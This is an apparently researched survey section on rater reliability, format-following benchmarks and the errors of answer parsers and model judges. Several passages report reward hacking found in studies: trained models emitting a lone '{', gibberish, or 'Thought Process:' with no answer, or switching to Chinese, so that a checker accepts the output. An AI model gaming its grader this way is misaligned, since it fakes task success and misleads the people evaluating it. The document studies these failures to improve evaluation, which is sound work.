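Many raters may simply not pay attention, as an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time. One had picked a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific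 and accurate.

This casts more doubt on raters' explanations, including the written reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference, than on their choices. Wu tested whether people noticed a swap afterwards, not whether they would choose the same reply again, and some participants who missed the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. But Xu and Jurgens cite work in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

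Raters disagree more often on vague requests than on clear ones, which suggests that inattention doesn't explain most disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors on whether AI replies to health questions met particular criteria. A separate group of doctors had already labelled some of the questions as missing context or ambiguously phrased. The raters disagreed in 28.0% of the cases based on those questions, and in 13.2% of the cases where the question had no such problem. Medical uncertainty made almost no difference (13.4%), which suggests that the doctors could cope with a hard question as long as they knew what it was.

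A few bad raters didn't cause the disagreement either. The doctor's identity accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing seven unusual doctors' votes hardly changed the rate of disagreement.

That doesn't rule out carelessness. Missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained. No doctor graded the same case twice, so the analysis can't separate a considered difference of opinion from a careless grade. Zhang and colleagues' causes have a similar weakness. The researchers assigned them afterwards by reading the pairs, so a split that looks like two readings of a request may have begun with a rater who skimmed one of the replies.

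A better test for artifact types would be to show raters the same file and chat table twice, and to tell half the raters what the user planned to do with the figures. Raters who contradict themselves even when they know the purpose are probably being careless. If each rater is consistent but the group disagrees only when the purpose is missing, the disagreement comes from what the request leaves out.

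Labeling mistakes do the most damage to training when the choice is close. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. The reward model kept most of its signal when the reversed pairs were the ones with the clearest winners, but lost nearly all of it when they were the closest pairs. A file and a chat table with the same correct figures are likely to be a close pair whenever the request would fit either.

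## Benchmarks that test whether models follow a stated format

Raters disagree about form partly because many requests don't specify it. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by writing requests that state the exact form, such as JSON and nothing else. A program or a model judge can then check the output without guessing what the user wanted. Most of these benchmarks test the text of a reply rather than files, so they are more relevant to case C (correct JSON in a code fence) than to case A.

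### IFEval and FoFo

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which later benchmarks still use as a point of comparison. IFEval has 541 prompts containing 25 kinds of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, or the whole output in JSON. The program checks nothing else. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, and any reply within that limit passes, even if it names the wrong person.

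Even simple checks can go wrong. Suppose a prompt tells the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the sentence in bold. Chat models make bold text by adding asterisks, so a program that looks for the exact words won't find them. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. The strict score uses the reply as the model wrote it. For the loose score, the program makes eight versions of the reply: one unchanged, and the others without the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. If $T_t(r)$ is version $t$ of reply $r$, and strict checking gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

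$$\text{loose}(r) = \max_{t=1,\dots,8} \text{strict}(T_t(r))$$

so one passing version is enough.

The bold postscript passes only the loose check. So does correct JSON after the line "Sure, here is the answer:", an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025). The output in case C would also pass the loose check, because one of the eight versions drops the first and last lines, which usually removes a code fence. But the strict program in case C loads the data without dropping any lines, so the loose score is too generous for that user. Loose scoring can also miss real failures, since a reply that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed. Zhou and colleagues use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

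The choice between strict and loose scoring made little difference to the results. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 Small, a weaker Google model, rose from 43.1% to 47.0%. Most failures therefore involved more than a stray introduction or bold type.

FoFo, by Xia and colleagues, is harder and closer to professional work. Its 494 tasks cover 248 formats from fields such as law, finance and manufacturing, and include the diabetes prescription described earlier. GPT-4 judged the replies on format alone.

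A model's score on a general benchmark gives some idea of how well it follows formats, but not enough to choose between two similar models. Xia and colleagues went further, concluding that format-following is independent of the quality of a model's content. Their best evidence is two small open models, OpenChat V3.2-super and WizardLM 13B V1.2, which were almost level on two benchmarks of general answer quality but scored 31.2% and 63.5% on FoFo. "Independent" is too strong, however, because FoFo scores have a correlation of about 0.82 with scores on MT-Bench, one of the general benchmarks, across the 11 of the 13 models that have both. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which did well on both, account for much of this. Among the nine open models, the correlation is about 0.45.

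FoFo's scores are also probably too high. Five experts reviewed GPT-4's verdicts on 100 replies from one model, Mistral 7B, and disagreed with 16. In all 16, GPT-4 had passed a reply that should have failed. Xia and colleagues allow for this by lowering the model's score by 16%, from 46.9% to 39.4%. But 16 false passes in 100 randomly chosen replies would mean a drop of 16 percentage points, to about 31%.

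Some of the faults GPT-4 overlooked were gaps in content, such as a missing address or too few examples. A document's sections are hard to specify without also specifying some of their content, so even FoFo doesn't completely separate form from substance.

### What happens when only the format counts

In *REFF*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built FormatBench from ten kinds of task. It scores format and quality separately. A program checks the format of each output, and a measure suited to the task, such as translation accuracy, scores the quality. In one task, the model divides a talk into subtitles with at most two lines per block and 42 characters per line. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, followed the format only 21.6% of the time.

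Yao and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning, using the format checker's result as the reward and penalizing the model for drifting too far from its original version. Its format score on subtitles rose to 95.0%, while its quality score hardly changed (47.3 before training and 46.4 after).

The same method worked less well on a chemistry task, in which the model turns a written laboratory procedure into code. Training raised the share of valid programs from 13.3% to 52.6%. But in the example Yao and colleagues examined, the model had written a short, simple program that had nothing to do with the procedure. They didn't score quality on this task because it required expert knowledge, so it isn't clear how often this happened. The program had the right form but almost no substance, which is the reverse of case C. A developer who rewarded only the file type in case A could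 similarly get spreadsheets that open properly but contain very little.

### FIREBENCH and output for other programs

*FIREBENCH*, the business benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has 2,470 test items, of which 1,300 concern output format. For 1,000 of these, it takes 100 questions from tests of reasoning and long-document reading and asks for the answers in 21 formats, including JSON, XML and various brackets or markers around the final answer. Every combination would make 2,100 items, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The other 300 items present 100 programming problems in three formats each, and the model must keep its reasoning, code and explanation in separate parts. Programs check all of the formats.

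The overall score below averages six categories, which also include sorting tables, asking customers questions in a set order, and declining to answer when unsure.

| Model | Output format | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 65.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Medium Thinking | 62.2% | 72.7% |
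| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.6% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 54.3% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 39.9% | 66.6% |

All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A high overall score didn't always mean a high format score: DeepSeek V3.1 came first overall but tenth of 11 on format. In all three pairs of related models, the version that reasons at length before answering scored higher overall but lower on format.

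Much of the difficulty seems to come from unfamiliar formats. Models often encounter mathematical answers in the form `\boxed{A}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Instruct both used it correctly every time. When the prompt asked for `\boxed[A]`, with square brackets, GPT-4.1 succeeded only 53% of the time and Qwen3 Instruct 73%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models memorise common formats rather than learning to follow any format. The prompt includes an example with square brackets, and a program that requires them would reject the usual form, though a person might also take them for a typing error and "correct" them.

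### ReFormBench and a model's own habits

Telling a model not to use bullet points is a weak test if it wouldn't have used them anyway. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore first recorded how each of ten models answered 910 questions with no formatting instructions. They then wrote 5,000 instructions, each adding three formatting requirements to one of the questions. A requirement counts as opposing a model's habit if it forbids something in the model's original answer or demands something missing from it.

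The first of their two metrics, the Three-Constraint Pass Rate (TCPR), is the share of instructions that the model follows completely. If $y_{i,j}$ is 1 when the reply to instruction $i$ meets requirement $j$, and 0 when it doesn't, then for $N$ instructions

$$\text{TCPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i,1}\,y_{i,2}\,y_{i,3}$$

The second, the Equal-Weight Multi-Constraint Correction Rate (EMCR), covers only requirements that oppose the model's habits, and tests whether the model meets them consistently. It takes these requirements one, two and three at a time. A set of $K$ requirements succeeds only if the model meets each of them in every instruction where it appears. $R_K$ is the share of sets of size $K$ that succeed, and

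$$\text{EMCR} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + R_3}{3}$$

A set counts only if its members appear together in at least one instruction and cover at least two instructions between them.

In an example from Gao and colleagues, a model's free answer has a bullet list and a closing offer of help, but no headings. Three instructions for the same question then produce these results:

| Instruction | No bullet list | Use headings | No closing offer | Other requirements |
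|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | met | none |
| 2 | met | missed | not included | one, met |
| 3 | met | not included | not included | two, met |

The model followed two of the three instructions completely, so its TCPR is 66.7%. For EMCR, two requirements appear often enough to be counted individually. The model always avoided bullet lists but missed the headings once, so $R_1$ is 1/2. All three pairs of requirements count, but the two that include headings fail, so $R_2$ is 1/3. The set of all three also fails, so $R_3$ is 0. The EMCR is the average of these three values, 27.8%, which is less than half the TCPR.

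The full results were as follows. The last column is $R_3$, the rate for sets of three.

| Model | TCPR | EMCR | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.82% | 64.72% | 50.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.99% | 62.31% | 46.42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.08% | 60.63% | 43.42% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.82% | 60.34% | 43.71% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.76% | 55.50% | 37.07% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.39% | 44.81% | 24.72% |
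| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.46% | 47.84% | 30.66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.09% | 42.33% | 22.00% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 56.33% | 34.04% | 16.22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.81% | 40.12% | 20.55% |

The two metrics rank the models similarly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-27B swap places, as do the bottom two, and the other six keep their positions. Each model's usual behavior determines which requirements count towards its EMCR, so the models are not all scored on exactly the same requirements.

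The top score of 50.02% for sets of three looks worse than it is. For Kimi K3, each of these sets covers about nine instructions on average, and success means meeting every one of at least 11 separate requirements. A model that met each requirement 94% of the time would meet all 11 only about half the time. Gao and colleagues also removed the easiest instructions before the test.

A separate experiment with Qwen3.6-27B, which put each requirement in its own prompt, gives a better idea of how much habits matter. The model met 86.8% of the requirements that opposed its habits and 91.3% of the rest. The 4.5-point gap is noticeable, but the model could usually depart from its habits when told to.

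Gao and colleagues also improved Qwen3.5-9B's scores by adding a standard reminder to list the requirements, plan a minimal structure, leave out extras and check the reply before answering. TCPR rose from 52.8% to 65.2%, and EMCR from 40.3% to 46.1%. They didn't check whether the content of the replies got better or worse.

All these figures depend partly on two model judges, which disagreed on about 12% of the verdicts in the main test. The researchers reviewed roughly a third of those disagreements by hand but did not review any verdicts on which the judges agreed.

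*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) also tests habits, but it draws them from conventions in training data rather than from each model's answers. (Harness-IF does something similar for coding agents.) One of its prompts asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without separate paragraphs, numbers or bullets. On English prompts of this kind, scores ranged from 16.0% for Qwen3-30B Instruct to 72.7% for GPT-5. Reasoning seemed to help on these prompts, where the thinking version of Qwen3 235B scored 57.9% and the instruct version 21.7%. On *FIREBENCH*'s format items, however, the instruct version was well ahead. Long reasoning may help a model recognize an unusual request without helping it produce the exact brackets required at the end.

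### Does a strict format make the answer worse?

Requiring a format can affect the substance of an answer as well as its presentation. If asking for JSON makes a model reason less well, the answer will still be worse after a grader removes the JSON formatting.

This is difficult to measure, because a parser may miss a correct answer in the wrong format and count it as an error. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, therefore distinguish accuracy within the required format from accuracy regardless of format. The second usually requires people to read the outputs, so they estimate it:

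$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of outputs both correct and in the format}}{\text{share of outputs in the format}}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 outputs follow the format and 45 of those are correct. Accuracy within the format is 45%, because outputs that break the format count as wrong. The estimate of accuracy regardless of format is 45 out of 60, or 75%. This estimate assumes that the other 40 outputs are correct just as often, which is unlikely if the model tends to break the format on hard questions.

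Even with this adjustment, Do and colleagues found large differences. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral 7B averaged 58.7% when it answered with a letter and 4.2% when it had to write out the chosen option. For the version of ChatGPT they tested, the gap was 19 points.

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, and can also enforce it while the model is writing by blocking any token (a small piece of text) that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later tested the two steps separately to find the cause of the lost accuracy, using four formats and questions in mathematics, science and logic. In six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Many researchers had blamed enforcement for the loss.

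Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format, but the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

The quality score of Qwen3-32B's writing also fell by 6.8 points when the model wrote directly in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The LaTeX commands themselves might have lowered the model judge's scores, so Lee and colleagues removed them and had the text judged again. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that the writing itself was worse. When the model wrote in plain text first and converted it afterwards, the score fell by only 0.5 points.

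*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) instead attributes the drop in scores to enforcing the format. On 200 school mathematics problems, asking for JSON lowered scores little or not at all, while enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a format does no harm in a fair comparison, and they offer a proof. Blocking invalid tokens redistributes their probability among the valid ones. If $P$ is the model's original chance of writing the right answer, enforcement changes it to $P/Z$. To get $Z$, take the total probability the model gave to valid tokens at each step of that answer, and multiply these totals together. $Z$ is at most 1, so the chance never falls. With $P = 0.6$ and $Z = 0.8$, for example, it rises to 0.75.

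The proof assumes that the format allows the right answer and that the model has already finished the same reasoning in both cases, so it doesn't cover a model that has to reason inside the JSON. In the experiments on eleven open models, enforcement maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to comparisons between different prompts or formats.

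These results don't fully agree, and the model seems to matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano lost about 3 points in mathematics when the prompt asked for XML, and 59 when the system also enforced it. Developers can't assume that enforcing a format is safe for a particular model without testing it.

Studies agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model finish reasoning before it starts on the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that this restored performance whether the format came from a prompt, a built-in JSON setting or a required tool call. Stronger models had enough spare capacity not to need it. An assistant preparing a budget could likewise work out the figures before building the spreadsheet. None of these studies tested spreadsheets or slide decks, though, and most of their questions had a single right answer.

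### When the stated format is a mistake

Nearly all of these tests reward a model for following a stated format that nobody has reason to question. Zhou and colleagues filtered out prompts whose instructions clashed, and Gao and colleagues checked that a reply could meet all three requirements at once. This screening makes scoring fairer, but it also means a model seldom has good reason to depart from the format. In case E, where the user wants a PDF that colleagues can edit, such a test would pass an ordinary PDF and fail an editable spreadsheet with a note explaining the change.

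The closest exception among these benchmarks is the Question Correction group in *Inverse IFEval*. One question says that two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks how many they make in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good reply points out that none of the options is right and gives the correct number. A model that picks one anyway follows the multiple-choice format but gives a wrong answer.

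Many models picked a letter or otherwise failed. On the English questions, gpt-oss-120b did best with 65.9%, GPT-5 scored 60.0%, and half of the 22 models scored below 30%. The thinking version of Qwen3 235B was much better than the instruct version at unusual formatting, but here it scored 5.9% and the instruct version scored 34.8%. Each language had only about 45 questions, but the Chinese results show the same pattern (17.0% against 45.2%).

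A model that ignores any request that looks wrong will handle users' mistakes well but fail users who mean what they say. In another group of questions in *Inverse IFEval*, the model must answer ten easy questions and deliberately get five wrong. The best model at Question Correction, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 32.6% on these in English.

Question Correction is still easier to grade than case E, because the arithmetic has one right answer and the user loses nothing by hearing it. A test closer to case E would pair requests that name the same file type for different purposes, such as "a PDF so I can print it" and "a PDF so my team can edit it". A model that always sent an ordinary PDF would fail half the test, and so would one that always sent a spreadsheet.

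## How answer parsers and model judges treat form

A benchmark's scores depend on its grader, and graders make their own mistakes about form. Some fail an output with the right substance because the answer is in an unexpected place or notation, which is a false rejection. Others reward an output for looking right, whatever it contains, which is a false acceptance if it leads them to pass a wrong answer. Answer parsers are more prone to false rejections and model judges to false acceptances, though both have exceptions.

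### A correct answer that failed

In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) compared several graders on the output of LAMBDA, a system that answers questions about data by writing and running code. They gave LAMBDA 153 questions, each with a data file and a single number as the right answer.

One question asked for the probability, rounded to the nearest hundredth, that a randomly chosen loan belongs to someone who has a mortgage or owns their home. The right answer is 0.61. LAMBDA wrote a short program that calculated this probability and printed it after a label repeating the question. The program also printed the first five rows of the data, which had 55 columns. LAMBDA then wrote that the probability was approximately 0.61.

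The answer parser split LAMBDA's output into blocks and scored each block by how many of the question's keywords it contained, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". The program's code scored highest, so the parser took the answer from there instead of from the printed result. The code included `round(probability, 2)`, which rounds to two decimal places. The parser took the 2 as LAMBDA's answer, and the grader marked it wrong. In a second run, LAMBDA did the same calculation, but the parser picked the printed result and the answer passed.

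This was the strict stage of the grading. It allows up to three candidate numbers, takes the one closest to the right answer, and accepts it if the relative error is under 2%. With $c$ for the candidate and $a$ for the right answer, the test is

$$\frac{|c - a|}{|a|} < 0.02$$

For the 2 in the rounding command, the error is 1.39/0.61, or about 228%. The strict stage is lenient in one way, because it passes an output with three different numbers if any of them is right.

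Answers that fail go to a lenient stage. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the whole output, decides which number LAMBDA meant as its final answer, and accepts it if it is within 3%. It found the 0.61. A person then read all 153 transcripts and judged 72 answers right and 81 wrong, which gave these error counts:

| Grader | Right answers rejected (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
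| Strict, taking the last number in the output | 53 | 0 |
| Strict, with the keyword parser | 10 | 0 |
| Strict with the keyword parser, then lenient | 2 | 0 |

The last-number parser did badly because LAMBDA tends to end its replies with a numbered list of next steps. When the right answer was 0.20, for example, the parser took a 2 from such a list.

These results also depended on follow-up prompts. On 98 of the 153 questions, the software found no answer or too many candidates, so it prompted LAMBDA to reply with only the number. Without these prompts, the lenient grader would have recognised only 25 of the 72 right answers. Zheng and Hsu attribute this mostly to long-winded replies, but in both examples they describe in detail, LAMBDA's first reply only displayed the data and contained no answer.

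The person who labelled the answers could see the automated grades, and no second person checked the labels. The automated grading accepted none of the 81 wrong answers, but that result is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate of up to about 4%. The study covers one system and only single-number answers, which should be the easiest kind to grade.

### How often rule-based checkers reject correct answers

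Most measurements of false rejections come from mathematics, where developers use rule-based checkers to compare a model's answer with a reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they also rejected about 14% of correct answers. That share was 22% on the hardest set of mathematics problems and over 40% on science questions. A checker may not recognise, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The checkers also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

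*TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of the answers one checker marked wrong were correct, and that the checker rejected them mainly because the answer or the reference contained ordinary words. This figure is larger than Huang and colleagues' 14%, but it is a share of the rejected answers, whereas theirs is a share of the correct ones. If a model gets 70 of 100 problems right and a checker rejects 14% of those 70 answers, the checker rejects about 10 correct answers along with the 30 wrong ones, so about a quarter of its rejections are mistakes.

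Many of the reasons checkers reject correct answers are trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, then ran four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With one popular library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation, such as a final full stop, caused 93% of the failures. Another setting of the same library gave a different verdict on about half of the pairs of original and rewritten answers, so two benchmark scores may not be comparable if the researchers used different settings. These percentages don't measure how many real answers a checker would reject, because models don't produce all the variants equally often.

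One of Xin's four checkers also predictably accepted some wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted every such off-by-one answer when the correct answer was at least 10,000, and none when it was smaller.

Programs designed for the task can be much more accurate. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote a separate checker for each theorem. One of the researchers reviewed 101 acceptances and 76 rejections by these checkers and disagreed with two of each.

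### When strict parsing is right

A rejection is a mistake only if the recipient could have used the output. The loan question came with a request for a number, and a person reading the reply would have seen 0.61 immediately. A strict program in case C can't use fenced JSON, so a grader that removed the fence before checking would be too lenient, as IFEval's loose score is.

A grader's parser should therefore accept whatever the recipient can use. Python's standard number conversion, for example, ignores a line break after "0.61" but raises an error if a full stop follows the number. A grader standing in for a Python program that uses this conversion should ignore the line break and reject the full stop, while a grader standing in for a person should ignore both.

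Xin's audit similarly records which forms each checker is supposed to handle and counts a rejection as an error only when the answer was in one of those forms. The same principle protects models from tests with unstated requirements, such as the file paths in Terminal-Bench.

### What model-based checkers accept

A language model can recognise that two differently written answers are the same, so it is an obvious replacement for a brittle parser. The advantage depends on the kind of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that training with rule-based and model-based checkers gave similar results when the answers were mostly simple numbers, but very different results when they were complex mathematical objects.

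*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checkers' errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. One reward model, by contrast, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

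These error rates affect training. If $\rho^+$ is the rate of false acceptances, $\rho^-$ is the rate of false rejections, and the errors are random, then they scale the learning signal by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is about 0.90 for the first MATH-500 checker and 0.50 for the second. A model trained with the second would learn more slowly, and at $J = 0$ it would learn nothing. But many of a model judge's errors come from certain kinds of output rather than from chance, and a model in training can learn to produce those kinds of output.

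Huang and colleagues trained a small model to check answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test, and then used it to reward another model. After about 450 training steps, the second model's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The second model had learned to reply with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish, which the checker often accepted.

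Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases, in which models learned what form a judge or checker would accept. In work by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge rewarded even though no answer followed. Egashira and colleagues deliberately made a checker favor the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another experiment, their checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

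Huang and colleagues had more success when they ran the rule-based checker first and gave an ordinary language model only the answers that the checker rejected, much as in Zheng and Hsu's two stages. The trained model's average score on mathematics tests reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. Checkers that gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning were also much harder to fool. The two that the team tested accepted fake answers at most about 1% of the time in the main tests, while some general-purpose models accepted certain kinds more than half the time.

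### A preference for markdown

When a judge compares two acceptable outputs, neither has to be wrong for form to influence the verdict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured this with 50 questions from five subject areas. For each question, a language model wrote an answer with the same content in two styles, plain prose and markdown (the simple markup that chat windows turn into headings, bullets and bold type). Five model judges compared the two answers, once in each order, and could call a tie. A tie was the expected verdict, so Soumik defined bias as

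$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

A score of +1 means the judge always chose markdown, and 0 means it showed no overall preference. The last column below comes from a separate comparison with people on 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | Bias, all subjects | Mathematics and reasoning | Creative writing | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
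| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

The order of the answers hardly mattered. When the two answers were identical, no judge's preference for the first or second position exceeded 0.04.

Markdown may be easier to read, in which case the judges would be right to prefer it. To test this, Soumik and a volunteer each read the 30 pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. One chose markdown in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, an average of 57%. A third person picked the first answer every time, so Soumik excluded those responses.

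Two people can't establish how much readers in general like markdown. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points, but that treats the 60 choices as independent, when they came from two people reading the same 30 pairs. It also can't account for how much other readers might differ. The two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them had designed the study. The check does show that these two readers chose markdown close to half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it almost every time.

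The human results are averages across subjects, so they can't show whether formatting has a real advantage for some of them. The judges' preference was generally strongest for technical and factual questions, where headings and lists can help a reader follow the steps, and Soumik accepts that this may explain part of the preference. Readability also depends on where the answer ends up, since markdown appears as stray asterisks and number signs in a plain-text email.

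Asking the judges to reason step by step first reduced bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4. Soumik recommends giving the answers the same formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. That makes sense for style, but not when the user has asked for a particular artifact type, because the judge would then be ignoring part of the request.

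The same preference could distort the score in case A, where a user asks for a spreadsheet and gets a markdown table in the chat. An assistant that made the spreadsheet might reply with one plain sentence saying where it had saved the file. A judge that sees only the two replies could easily prefer the table, since its figures are visible. Soumik's study didn't include files, so this is a guess.

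### Polished outputs that ignore the instruction

A more demanding test is whether a judge will reject an attractive output that doesn't do what the user asked. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar to test this, using 419 pairs of outputs in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In many of the 319 deliberately misleading pairs, a weaker model answered the real instruction and a stronger source answered a similar but different one, so the wrong output was often better written.

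GPT-4, the best judge at the time, chose correctly in 73.1% of the misleading pairs with a basic prompt. Experts agreed with one another on 95% of a sample. Two reward models did worse than guessing, at 31% and 38%, so they mostly chose the polished output. Telling GPT-4 to prioritize following the instruction raised its score to 80.8%. Its score rose to 82.8% when it also wrote its own criteria for each instruction and its own answer for comparison. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help, because GPT-4 tended to focus on the wrong output's superficial qualities.

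That last finding no longer holds for some newer models. Soumik ran 200 LLMBar pairs with the same five judges:

| Judge | Basic prompt | With a rubric | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% |

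The rubric helped little and made Llama clearly worse. Its five criteria were accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and none directly measured whether the output followed the instruction. A well-written answer to the wrong question can score highly on most of them. Zeng and colleagues' prompts worked better, probably because they explicitly mentioned following the instruction.

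*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) brings the test closer to how developers use judges in training. A judge ranks several outputs that meet different numbers of requirements, rather than choosing between two. All the outputs for an instruction come from the same model, which limits differences in style. The score is a correlation that equals 1 when the ranking matches the reference exactly and 0 when there is no relation. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of 22 judges at 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people. No dedicated reward model reached 0.2.

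The judges were better at confirming that an output met a requirement than at noticing that it didn't. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 for requirements met and 0.681 for requirements broken. People showed the same pattern, with 0.923 and 0.744. A missing spreadsheet is a broken requirement, so a judge is more likely to overlook it.

### Asking about each requirement separately

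Judges in *IF-RewardBench* did better when they marked each requirement than when they compared whole outputs. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared having a judge mark a whole rubric at once with having it answer a separate question about each criterion. The scores below average the judge's accuracy on criteria the output met and criteria it didn't meet, so guessing would score 50%.

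| Method | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time, verdicts only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion at a time, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Asking the judge about each criterion separately helped, as did having it reason, and the gains largely added up. Both changes also made judges more consistent with one another. When three judges marked one model's replies against the whole list of criteria at once, the share they considered met ranged from 55% to 80%. With separate questions and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%. The drawback is that a rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls to the judge.

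Model judges still make mistakes on difficult cases. On the benchmark's hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that decided the reference answers for this set, which probably helped it. People agreed with only 85% of a sample of the benchmark's reference answers, so small differences near the top mean little. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

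Pan and colleagues suggest leaving criteria about format structure to rule-based programs, because these criteria are hard for model judges. Their figures support this only weakly. GPT-4o judged 66.8% of these criteria correctly, compared with 71.2% of all criteria, but o3-mini was more accurate on format structure (84.9%) than overall (81.4%).

For artifact types, the reason to divide the work between a program and a judge is simpler. A program can check whether a file exists and opens as a spreadsheet, using almost no compute and without being influenced by how the reply looks. But it can't determine that the PDF in case E is a poor choice for colleagues who need to edit the figures. That requires a judge that has read the request, and the results above suggest asking the judge about it separately.

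## Coding agents: wrong deliverables and faulty tests

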